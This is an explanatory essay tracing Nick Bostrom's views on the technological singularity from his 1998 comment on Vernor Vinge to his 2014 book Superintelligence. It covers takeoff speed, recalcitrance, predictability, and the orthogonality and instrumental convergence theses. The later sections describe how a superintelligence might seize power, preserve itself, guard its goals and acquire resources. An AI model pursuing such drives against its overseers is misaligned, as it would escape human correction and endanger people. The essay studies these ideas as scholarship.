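# Nick Bostrom on the singularity in 1998 and in Superintelligence (2014): speed, predictability and strategy

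## Vinge's essay, the 1998 symposium and Bostrom's reply

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. On some accounts, nobody can foresee what will happen after it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *Technological Singularity* (1993). In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wrote a short comment on it for an online symposium. He was a professor at Oxford by the time he returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both the comment and the book discuss how quickly the change would come, how much anyone can predict about the world that follows, and who or what would control it.

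In a definition drafted for an internet FAQ, Bostrom (1998) described a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. It might run on a computer, on a network, or in a human brain with extra circuitry. Uploading, which the 2014 book calls whole brain emulation, means scanning the synaptic structure of a brain and running the same computations on a computer. Bostrom explained in the same FAQ that if a person's identity lies in memories, values and attitudes, the person might survive uploading and would afterwards think as fast as the hardware allowed. Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical kind of manufacturing in which tiny machines place atoms precisely and can build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence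 to superintelligence. Writers call it "hard" or "fast" if it takes something like days or weeks, and "soft" or "slow" if it takes decades.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. From that trend, Vinge expected the event within thirty years. A colleague had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had already been promising as much for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

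Vinge supports his prediction of rapid change with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. They would also design even more intelligent machines, over even shorter periods.

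That last step comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes at length. Good wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

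Vinge's famous phrase about an "opaque wall across the future" originally described a problem for writers of "hard" science fiction like himself, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to it soon. Vinge also made this difficulty part of his account of the singularity, which he described as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His account rests on a distinction between weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, and strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. A dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would presumably still reach no human insight. Vinge thought that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so he accepted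 that some guesses are better than others.

Vinge was less certain of his prediction than his dates suggest. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would enjoy what Vinge called a golden age that was also an end of progress.

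### Hanson's symposium

By 1998 people interested in the far future often discussed the singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, thought that their conversations wandered too much to test the idea. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) reported having invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's writings. Thirteen of them did. The list of invitees, which Hanson published with the comments, includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Good, none of whom took part. Those who did were novelists, scientists and regulars of the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for transhumanists, who look to technology to change the human condition. Vinge answered the comments one by one, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could argue with him and the commentators on the mailing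 list.

Eight of the thirteen comments, including Bostrom's, reappeared as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*. The chapter lists their first publication as *Extropy Online* in 2000, but Hanson's announcement of 17 August 1998 already included an address where people could read all thirteen.

Vinge's earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He noticed that the commentators did not dispute this possibility and instead attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is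 much milder than the image of a wall. He still intuitively favoured the strong version but admitted that he had no killer argument for it. In a post to the list, Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that timing was the central remaining issue. He wrote that most people would grant that descendants a billion years from now might be past imagining, whereas Vinge expected a change of that order within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

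### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom's comment, "Singularity and Predictability", fills about three pages of the reprint. He begins by agreeing with Vinge that the singularity is one of the more likely scenarios but not a certainty. Three numbered parts follow, the first of which is about the word "singularity".

Different authors had used "the singularity" for different things, Bostrom observed, and sometimes the same author had done so on different occasions. He separated at least three:

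- Verticality: a moment at which technology begins to develop at an extremely high speed.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a moment beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. He also called this the "prediction horizon".

Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. If superhuman machines arrived and progress became explosive, but people had foreseen a fair amount of what followed, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, and worth settling only so that people would not talk past one another.

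Vinge's 1993 essay is unclear about which claim defines the singularity. He wrote that superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", which favours defining it by superintelligence. But the event he called the Singularity is a throwing-away of the old rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye, so it also involves speed and the failure of old models. In his reply to Bostrom, Vinge wrote that he saw Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. On this account, the creation of superhuman minds comes first, rapid change probably follows from it, and Unpredictability is reduced to the weaker claim that the new progress would be harder to understand.

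The second part of Bostrom's comment considers what would happen if superintelligence came without nanotechnology, or the reverse. He decides whether each case deserves the name "singularity" largely by how fast the world would change. He thought nanotechnology alone would make progress very fast by the standards of the day, but still too slow to count. The third part argues against Unpredictability and proposes what he called the track hypothesis, on which the future has only a few likely end states. In practice, then, he used "singularity" for the first two claims together and regretted that others had included the third, because it "does tend to create a mental block". Brin and colleagues include a comment by Hanson that makes the same complaint and also uses the words "mental block".

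The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg had also tried to sort the meanings of "singularity". Damien Broderick's comment in that collection repeats his list: a Transcension, in which people become something unknowable; an Inflexion Point, at which progress begins to level off; and a Wall, beyond which forecasting fails. These are pictures of the future, and at least the second is hard to combine with endless acceleration. Bostrom's three meanings are claims that may all be true or may fail separately. For instance, if superhuman machines arrived by small steps over several decades, the Superintelligence claim would hold without Verticality. Bostrom could therefore grant Vinge two of the claims and contest the third.

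Bostrom also distinguished the singularity from superintelligence in the FAQ on transhumanism, which he was assembling with others on the Extropians list that summer. On 14 July he added questions about the singularity, uploading and superintelligence to the plan. The draft section of 4 August gives each of them, and nanotechnology, its own question. Someone then asked why the section was titled "concepts" when most of its entries were technologies. Bostrom answered two days later that one reason was that he wanted to explain "what the singularity is supposed to be" and could fit it in nowhere else; it was "hardly an application". Superintelligence is treated there as something people might build, while the singularity is treated as a notion they hold. The wording of a quick email is weak evidence, but it agrees with the comment he wrote for Hanson in the same weeks.

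### The 2014 book and the word "singularity"

*Superintelligence* is subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, found that it roughly follows that order, covering how superintelligence might come about, what could go wrong, and what people might do beforehand. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, presents the book as a response to ideas he had met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. On the first page of the first chapter, Bostrom says the book is not about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or the singularity, which a reader from the Extropians list might have expected as its subject given that background.

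A few pages later, Bostrom writes that the term "singularity" has been used "confusedly in many disparate senses" and has gathered an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and associations are irrelevant to his argument, so he replaces the word with more precise terms. He keeps the idea of an intelligence explosion, and in particular the prospect of machine superintelligence.

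The first reason repeats Bostrom's 1998 complaint, but his remedy had changed. In the 1998 comment he distinguished three meanings of the word and kept using it, writing of "the post-singularity world". The second reason does not appear in that comment, but Broderick had raised a similar worry in the symposium about religious prophecies of the End Time and the Rapture. Confusion over the word's meaning continued after the book. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, begins by noting that people understand the hypothesis in various ways, then adopts a version in which accelerating growth in some quantity leads to a discontinuity in human history.

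Bostrom's refusal is also a matter of method. The book opens with Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom doesn't put much weight on this extrapolation because he thinks there are stronger reasons than fitting curves to the past for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously. In the 1998 terms, the book starts from the Superintelligence claim, and any Verticality has to follow from an account of how machines would improve.

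The comment is much weaker evidence of what Bostrom thought than the book, because Hanson limited it to 1,500 words and its subject was Vinge's views. If a topic fills a chapter of the book but is missing from the comment, Bostrom may not have considered it in 1998, or he may not have had room for it. For example, the comment proposes no date for the arrival of superintelligence, but Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he revised that same October.

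## How fast the change would come

When human-level machines will arrive is a separate question from how long they would then take to become superintelligent. Someone could expect the first to take a century and the second a week. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated that supercomputers would match the brain's raw power between 2004 and 2024, depending on how much detail a simulation of the brain needs. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to supply the software by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he wrote that he had only outlined a case for early arrival and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. In the 2014 book, he gives human-level machine intelligence a sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

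### Bostrom's case in 1998

In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom called superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology the two most important technologies ahead. He left open which would come first, because he thought either would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to work out nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain, but people would still need software to run on them. They might get it from neural networks or genetic algorithms, or by uploading outstanding human brains and running them at high speed. Bostrom's intuition was that, given enough hardware, neural networks or genetic algorithms would succeed in perhaps "as little as a few years", though he added that there was no way to be sure.

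If the software problem turned out to be very hard, the first superintelligences might be uploads, which would be superintelligent in Vinge's weak sense of human minds running fast. If uploading was impossible too, the singularity would have to wait until one of the two obstacles was overcome. Nanotechnology alone would make progress very fast by the standards of the day but would not bring a singularity, because someone would still have to design the complicated machines and medical instruments it could build. Bostrom presumed that several years would pass before nanotechnology produced most things. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still amount to a singularity. The Earth would not become a giant computer within days, but much else could change very quickly, especially if thoughts and experiences count among the important features of the world.

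Design work is therefore the bottleneck in the comment. In *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list on 8 September, Bostrom (1998) offered a way around it that he called the nanotech-uploading argument. The argument does not depend on how hard it is to write software for a superhuman mind. It supposes that in the first half of the twenty-first century people develop molecular nanotechnology and use it to upload human beings and make computers fast enough to run them. Drexler had sketched a mechanical nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain, so the best human minds could live through more than two thousand years in a day. In that time they would almost certainly design better computers. They could also run a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, without waiting for human experimenters, and build machines to gather more raw material.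 All this could happen in under 24 hours. Bostrom concluded that the singularity would come no later than uploading and might come before it.

Bostrom is right that a million days is about 2,738 years. But the figure measures only thinking time, and research needs other things too. Moss (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied two days later that a lone human with unlimited time probably could not recreate the achievements of a human society. Moss also doubted that a conventional computer could simulate a brain if chaotic processes affect how it works. The first objection is easier to answer, since Bostrom wrote of running several brains and software is easy to copy. In the 2014 book he suggests that a single scanned brain might be enough, because each copy could train in a different field. The 24 hours are also less dramatic than they sound, because they start only when someone already has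 the upload, the nanocomputer, the laboratory and enough raw materials.

Bostrom's paper on arrival dates relies on a slower mechanism. Even if nobody improved the software of a human-level AI, processors that doubled in speed every eighteen months would make it think eight times as fast after four and a half years. A few such doublings would produce weak superintelligence. Bostrom also expected funding to rise and a feedback loop in which AIs helped build better AIs. He noted that one AI could copy skills from another without repeating the training. In 1998 he therefore had arguments for a transition lasting several years and for one lasting a single day, but he did not say how likely he thought each was.

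### Vinge and Hanson on timing

Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would bring no singularity. He thought tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. Superhuman minds would prevent this, with Verticality as a side effect, because in his analogy with evolution, faster simulation brings faster progress. The transhumanist Max More, another commentator, doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI or that it would then change everything within weeks. Vinge replied that he expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer.

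Hanson (1998) did not think the analogy supported such speed. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, he read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as processors do, and made two objections based on economic growth. Growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century before, while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had since become vastly faster, but growth had hardly responded. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, answered that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter, and would come to dominate it within a few decades. Hanson granted that this was a plausible view of growth. But if computing power then kept growing at its 1998 rate, the economy might double every two years or so, and he was not sure this was as fast as Vinge meant.

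In his comment for the symposium, Hanson had challenged the feedback loop itself. He wrote that people who expect an explosion imagine an engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, and assume that this task stays equally hard. He thought it would get harder as the easy gains ran out, just as students learn the most valuable concepts first and factory workers improve more slowly with experience. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, because design tasks had become harder too.

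Vinge never gave a detailed answer. On 16 September he ranked the possibilities in the order he would bet on them, with a "very hard takeoff" first, followed by no singularity at all because programmers fail to manage complexity. He had not dismissed Bostrom's uploads, although he thought their most conservative form would give only weak superhumanity. Hanson gave up the same day, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

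### Takeoff in the 2014 book

Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* supplies much of what Hanson had asked for. Takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools of 2014. It ends with strong superintelligence, far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom admits that history favours the slow kind. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the nearest parallels to such a change, and both took decades at the very least. He nevertheless argues that a slow takeoff is improbable, using the relation

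dI/dt = O/R

in which I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality) and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Intelligence rises quickly if people or machines apply a great deal of skilled effort, if each improvement takes little effort, or both. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure the three quantities.

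Bostrom finds recalcitrance high on routes that don't involve machine intelligence. Better diet and schooling have already given rich countries most of what they can, and genetic enhancement would have little effect until the children grew up. Machines look more promising to him because their makers can improve their algorithms, their content (what the system knows) and their hardware. A project that lacked one key insight about algorithms might leap from below human level to far above it once it found that insight. Observers might also misjudge the distance between levels of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had taken part in the 1998 symposium, argued that people see a wide gap between a village idiot and Einstein, when the two are almost the same point on the scale of possible minds. Content could also improve quickly, since a machine that understood texts as well as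 a ten-year-old, but read at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. If a program ran on one personal computer, its owners could give it thousands of times as much hardware for a million dollars. Expanding a program that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more.

Optimization power would probably rise as well. A system that had reached human level would attract investors and researchers, and later it might do most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each gain in intelligence increases the effort going into the next, so a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance rises a little. In one of his examples, a system doubles in capability every eighteen months under constant outside effort. After the crossover, the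 next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capability would become infinite after eighteen months if there were no physical limits.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" but that nobody can rule out a slow one. This is more cautious than his 1998 list post, and the argument no longer depends on nanotechnology coming first.

The importance of recalcitrance is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that I starts at 1 and that the system supplies all the effort itself, so that O = I per year.

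| Recalcitrance | Growth | I after 0.9 years | Time until I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | dI/dt = I (exponential) | 2.46 | 6.9 years |
| R = 1/I | dI/dt = I² (infinite at one year) | 10 | just under 1 year |
| R = I | dI/dt = 1 (linear) | 1.9 | 999 years |

The year is an arbitrary unit. If the system worked a thousand times faster, every duration would shrink by the same factor, and constant recalcitrance would give a thousandfold gain in two and a half days. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on how fast the machine works as well as on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom's argument about uploads and Vinge's about simulations concerned the machine's speed, while Hanson's about the engineer concerned recalcitrance.

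Hanson had described the middle row of the table sixteen years before the book. If a 1% improvement always takes the same effort, the effort per unit of intelligence falls as intelligence rises, so R = 1/I. Hanson saw that intelligence would then "explode to infinity within a finite time". He objected, in Bostrom's terms, that R does not fall like this. But showing that improvement gets harder is not enough to make his case. If the effort needed for a 1% gain grows in proportion to intelligence, R is constant and growth is still exponential. For growth to slow to linear, that effort has to grow with the square of intelligence.

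### Objections to the 2014 case

Hanson returned to the subject in November 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky that the two later made into a book. Hanson wrote that some sets of tools help improve one another and so improve together especially quickly, but that such bursts of improvement "usually run out quickly". Bostrom partly agrees. He expects recalcitrance to fall sharply when the first brain emulation works, and perhaps to rise again once programmers have made the obvious improvements. He and Hanson disagree about how far a system would get before improvement slowed.

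Readers of the chapter have questioned whether the easy improvements would still be available once a machine reached human level. In an online reading group's discussion, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one commenter asked why a machine that could read at enormous speed would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same question applies to cheap hardware. Another participant replied that a less intelligent system might be unable to use these resources at all, but conceded that one would then have to explain the sudden jump in ability. Language models developed since the book support the first commenter's point about reading. Their makers trained them on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do a researcher's work, so the gains from reading came early and over several years.

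The philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts that better hardware, more data and improved emulations would all help, but finds no reason to think they would help enough to bring about superintelligence. He thinks the suggestion that one insight might be missing only restates the hope of an intelligence explosion. This seems a fair criticism of the strength of Bostrom's evidence. It does not show that recalcitrance would be high, which Thorstad argues separately.

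One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Bostrom meant his example of a system that doubles every eighteen months under constant effort to roughly match Moore's law, but Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. The research needed to keep it going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This correction matters less than it seems. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over that period, and so did the number added each year. Since effort rose only eighteenfold, recalcitrance, measured as effort per unit of improvement, fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If it kept falling at that rate, the feedback loop would still produce faster than exponential growth.

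The result changes if one measures intelligence by what computers can do. Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If machines gained the same amount of intelligence every year while the effort rose eighteenfold, then recalcitrance also rose eighteenfold, and there is no explosion. Vinge had similarly suggested in his reply to More that, if the singularity never came, analysts in 2050 might explain that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and was careful not to claim that it was true.

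A defender of Bostrom can reply that whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same record looks linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Neither is obviously the right unit for intelligence. Assessing the feedback loop requires a measure of how much AI research a system can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings provide.

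Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks avoids this difficulty. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power plants are likely candidates for the slow part. The argument is strong against a takeoff of hours or days that needs new hardware, and Bostrom himself says that building factories normally takes several years. It is much weaker against a moderate takeoff. Research that went ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year, which may or may not be enough to get from human level to superintelligence.

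The feedback loop should begin to show before Bostrom's crossover. In his example of a system that doubles every eighteen months, once the system supplied a tenth of the total effort, it would already be improving about 11% faster than people alone could improve it. If a laboratory used AI for much of its own research and its progress still stayed on trend, either the AI's net contribution would still be small or rising recalcitrance would be cancelling it out. In the second case, the laboratory would resemble the chipmakers, who needed ever more researchers to keep up Moore's law.

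## Whether the world afterwards can be predicted

The longest part of Bostrom's 1998 comment argues against Unpredictability, the claim that nobody could know more than a little about the world after the singularity. This is a much stronger claim than that people know little about it now, which most would admit. Bostrom argued that people who believed Unpredictability would have no reason to try to bring about a desirable singularity, because they could not anticipate how their present actions would affect what followed.

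That unwelcome consequence does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to demand a good argument for Unpredictability before giving up. Attempts at prediction waste a little effort if the claim is true, but people who wrongly believed it would miss their chance to influence the outcome. Bostrom therefore tried to make some predictions.

### Colonization and competition

Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading through space as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicts Vinge's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilizations if intelligent life is common. Vinge had suggested that civilizations past their own singularities might be too weird for anyone to interact with. But even a very weird civilization would be hard to miss if it rebuilt every planet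 it reached.

The comment gives no argument for the colonization wave, but Bostrom (1997) had already given one in *Predictions from Philosophy?*. Whatever a civilization values, it can have more of it by colonizing space than by staying at home. Expansion would also protect it against any aggressive civilization that was also expanding. This would take few resources, because a single von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, could start the whole process. Bostrom thought it would be extraordinary if, among billions of civilizations, none ever launched a probe. He found it more likely that some step in the evolution of intelligent life is so improbable that hardly any civilizations get that far.

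The same paper contains a good reply to this argument. Suppose every advanced civilization develops superintelligent machines, and there is some sound reason not to colonize space. Each machine might discover that reason and either persuade its government or take power itself. Bostrom called this the strong convergence hypothesis and judged it less implausible than it first seems. If it were true, people might predict the wrong policy because they had not found the reason themselves. Vinge did not press this point, but he wrote in reply to another commentator, the novelist David Brin, that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity does.

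Bostrom also expected economics to predict some of the behaviour of independent, competing superintelligences. An agent that wasted its resources would presumably lose ground to rivals that did not. But he suspected that there might not be several competitors.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom thought that anyone who knew the values of the people building the first superintelligence might be able to make much more detailed predictions. He argued that humans will create the superintelligences that govern the world after the singularity, or may even become them, so humans should be able to influence their values. Advanced technology would then let the superintelligences make the world conform to those values. Unless the builders made a serious mistake, their values would determine what the world would be like.

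This argument works only if the values last. Bostrom rejected the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would revolt against its assigned purpose and choose a worthier one. He argued that such a tendency is at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

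Bostrom supposed that only a fairly small number of values would be common among the most influential people when the first superintelligence arrived. Each value defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value counts as good. He predicted that the world would probably settle into one of these states, with matter throughout the colonized region gradually forming "value-maximal structures". He called this the track hypothesis, because once events took one of these courses, they would follow it to the end.

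Bostrom (1997) gave an earlier version in *Attractors and Values*, a mailing-list post of 1 February 1997, and reused most of it in *Predictions from Philosophy?*. In the post, he wrote about whole civilizations and treated superintelligence as only one of the things that would make them better at getting what they want. Technology would also let people reshape their desires to fit their higher-order desires, meaning their desires about what to desire. If influential people had only a few desires at the highest level, civilization could end up in only a few states.

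He illustrated this with what he called a "somewhat ludicrous story". In it, every civilization like ours develops one of two zealous religions. That religion uses drugs and electrodes to win converts, takes over the Earth, and fills the cosmos with giant spinning prayer wheels. Someone who knew which religion had appeared could predict the far future while knowing almost nothing about the events in between.

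Bostrom then listed some possible end states, which he said he had picked "out of the hat":

- as much pleasure as possible
- whatever present humans, on average, want to want
- as much consciousness or deep experience as possible
- as much reproduction as possible
- as much practical utility as possible, such as safety and computing power
- annihilation, voluntary or involuntary

Bostrom pointed out that involuntary annihilation is not a value, but he included it as "a very real possibility". Annihilation does not fit the 1998 version, in which every track ends in the state that some value rates highest.

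The hypothesis also requires a single value to become completely dominant. If people who valued pleasure and people who valued reproduction divided the universe between them, each possible division would be a different end state, so even two values would allow any number of futures. Bostrom referred in the comment to the value that "will actually become dominant", but he did not argue that any single value would.

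Bostrom acknowledged that someone who knew the dominant value might still know little about the future. It might be too hard to compute which physical structure maximizes that value. Nobody knows, for instance, what the universe would have to look like to contain the most pleasure. Even if people knew the answer in the abstract, they might be unable to imagine living in such a world. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still usefully predict many aspects of their behaviour.

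### Whether people could understand superhuman minds

Hanson thought the comparison with goldfish was a bad one because it treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another much higher up. For Hanson, the important difference is whether a mind can handle abstractions. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas even quite stupid computer programs can take in most things explained to them in enough detail. Humans have general language and several sciences of the mind, so they should be able to learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

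Hal Finney accepted a similar comparison, with insects, but pointed out that insects cope fairly well with humans. A butterfly probably understands nothing, but evolution has given it a rough model of the world in which humans are large animals to avoid. The model works, since some of the humans who approach butterflies want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. None of these insects can predict the full range of human behaviour, but they predict the parts that matter to them well enough. Finney suggested that people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans whose thoughts were far beyond them.

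However, insects' models of people improved through natural selection, as individuals with bad models died, and humans could hardly rely on that method with the first superintelligence. A butterfly's model also doesn't help it anticipate insecticide. Hanson's argument has a different gap, because knowing how a mind works in general is not enough to predict what it will do next. For example, a beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will make.

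Vinge, who had by then retreated to his milder claim, described a kind of superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. He thought self-awareness was probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. A superhuman's self-awareness might not be much deeper than a person's, while its unconscious processes coordinated vast amounts of information. Such a creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge added that if takeoff was slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. Bostrom wanted predictions for a similar reason.

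### Predicting goals in the 2014 book

Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* closely follows Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In both, he defends two theses about what a superintelligence would want. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

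In 1998 Bostrom used the example of park benches, and *Superintelligence* makes the same point with paperclips, digits of pi and grains of sand on a beach. But in the book he can imagine why someone would build such a machine. A program that counts digits of pi is much easier to write than one that measures human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry might choose the meaningless goal. This weakens the track hypothesis, because the result can be predicted from the builders' values only if they manage to put those values into the machine.

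Taken alone, the orthogonality thesis makes the future look harder to predict, since it widens the range of possible goals. Bostrom answers that there are at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want:

- Its design: if programmers can reliably give the system a particular goal, it will pursue that goal.
- Its inheritance: if the system began as an uploaded human, it may keep that person's motives, although uploading or later enhancement could corrupt them.
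- Convergent instrumental reasons: if some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent will probably recognize this and pursue them.

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom already relied on design and inheritance when he considered superintelligences that people had created or become. He also used convergence in one case, predicting the colonization wave without specifying what the superintelligence valued. In the book, he turns this into a general method. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Convergence lets a forecaster say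 something about an agent's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goal, whereas the track hypothesis required the forecaster to know first which value would dominate.

Bostrom used this method in 2012 to derive the colonization wave again. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to build defences and to compute better ways of running the planet. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, since each check would have some small value to it and it might have no better use for the resources. The result is the same expanding sphere, which stops growing only when the expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach. Bostrom notes that the argument may fail if rivals have already taken the resources, and that uncertainty about whether other superintelligences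 exist complicates it in ways nobody fully understands.

He had also improved his argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals. In 1998 he simply wrote that "of course" it would not change its most fundamental values. In 1997 he had considered an "autopotent" system, one with full knowledge of itself and full control over its own workings. Such a system would skip physics problems and switch on pleasure directly if it solved them only for pleasure, but it would have no reason to do this if its ultimate goal was to solve them, because pleasure would not provide the solutions. The 2012 paper extends this reasoning to changes in the goal itself. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. Bostrom now also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises so that others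 would trust it.

Convergence predicts an agent's aims better than its actions, since a superintelligence might pursue those aims in ways no human would think of. In the book, Bostrom adds that there may be important instrumental reasons that only a very intelligent agent would discover. He had raised the same difficulty in 1997 about a hidden reason not to colonize space. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, concluded that convergence makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable", which seems about right.

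### Objections to the two theses

A superintelligence might discover moral truths and act on them, whatever goal its builders had given it. Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection in a review that an online reading group reproduced in *Superintelligence 9*. The objection requires that there are moral facts, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them, and that believing them is enough to make an agent act. David Hume denied that beliefs alone can motivate anyone, but Bostrom's reply does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom says that an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, might be superb at planning without ever acquiring such beliefs, or might have nothing that resembles human beliefs and desires. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to insist that moral beliefs would override other desires, but he finds it harder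 to refute the suggestion that intelligence does not guarantee moral beliefs. Even if the objection succeeded, people could use it to predict a superintelligence's behavior only if they already knew what morality requires.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) challenges Bostrom's definition of intelligence. On an alternative conception, intelligence includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, so an intelligent agent could question the goals people gave it. Bostrom can accept this as another use of the word. He chose planning ability because it determines how much a machine could affect the world. A paperclip maximizer would be just as powerful even if it didn't count as fully rational.

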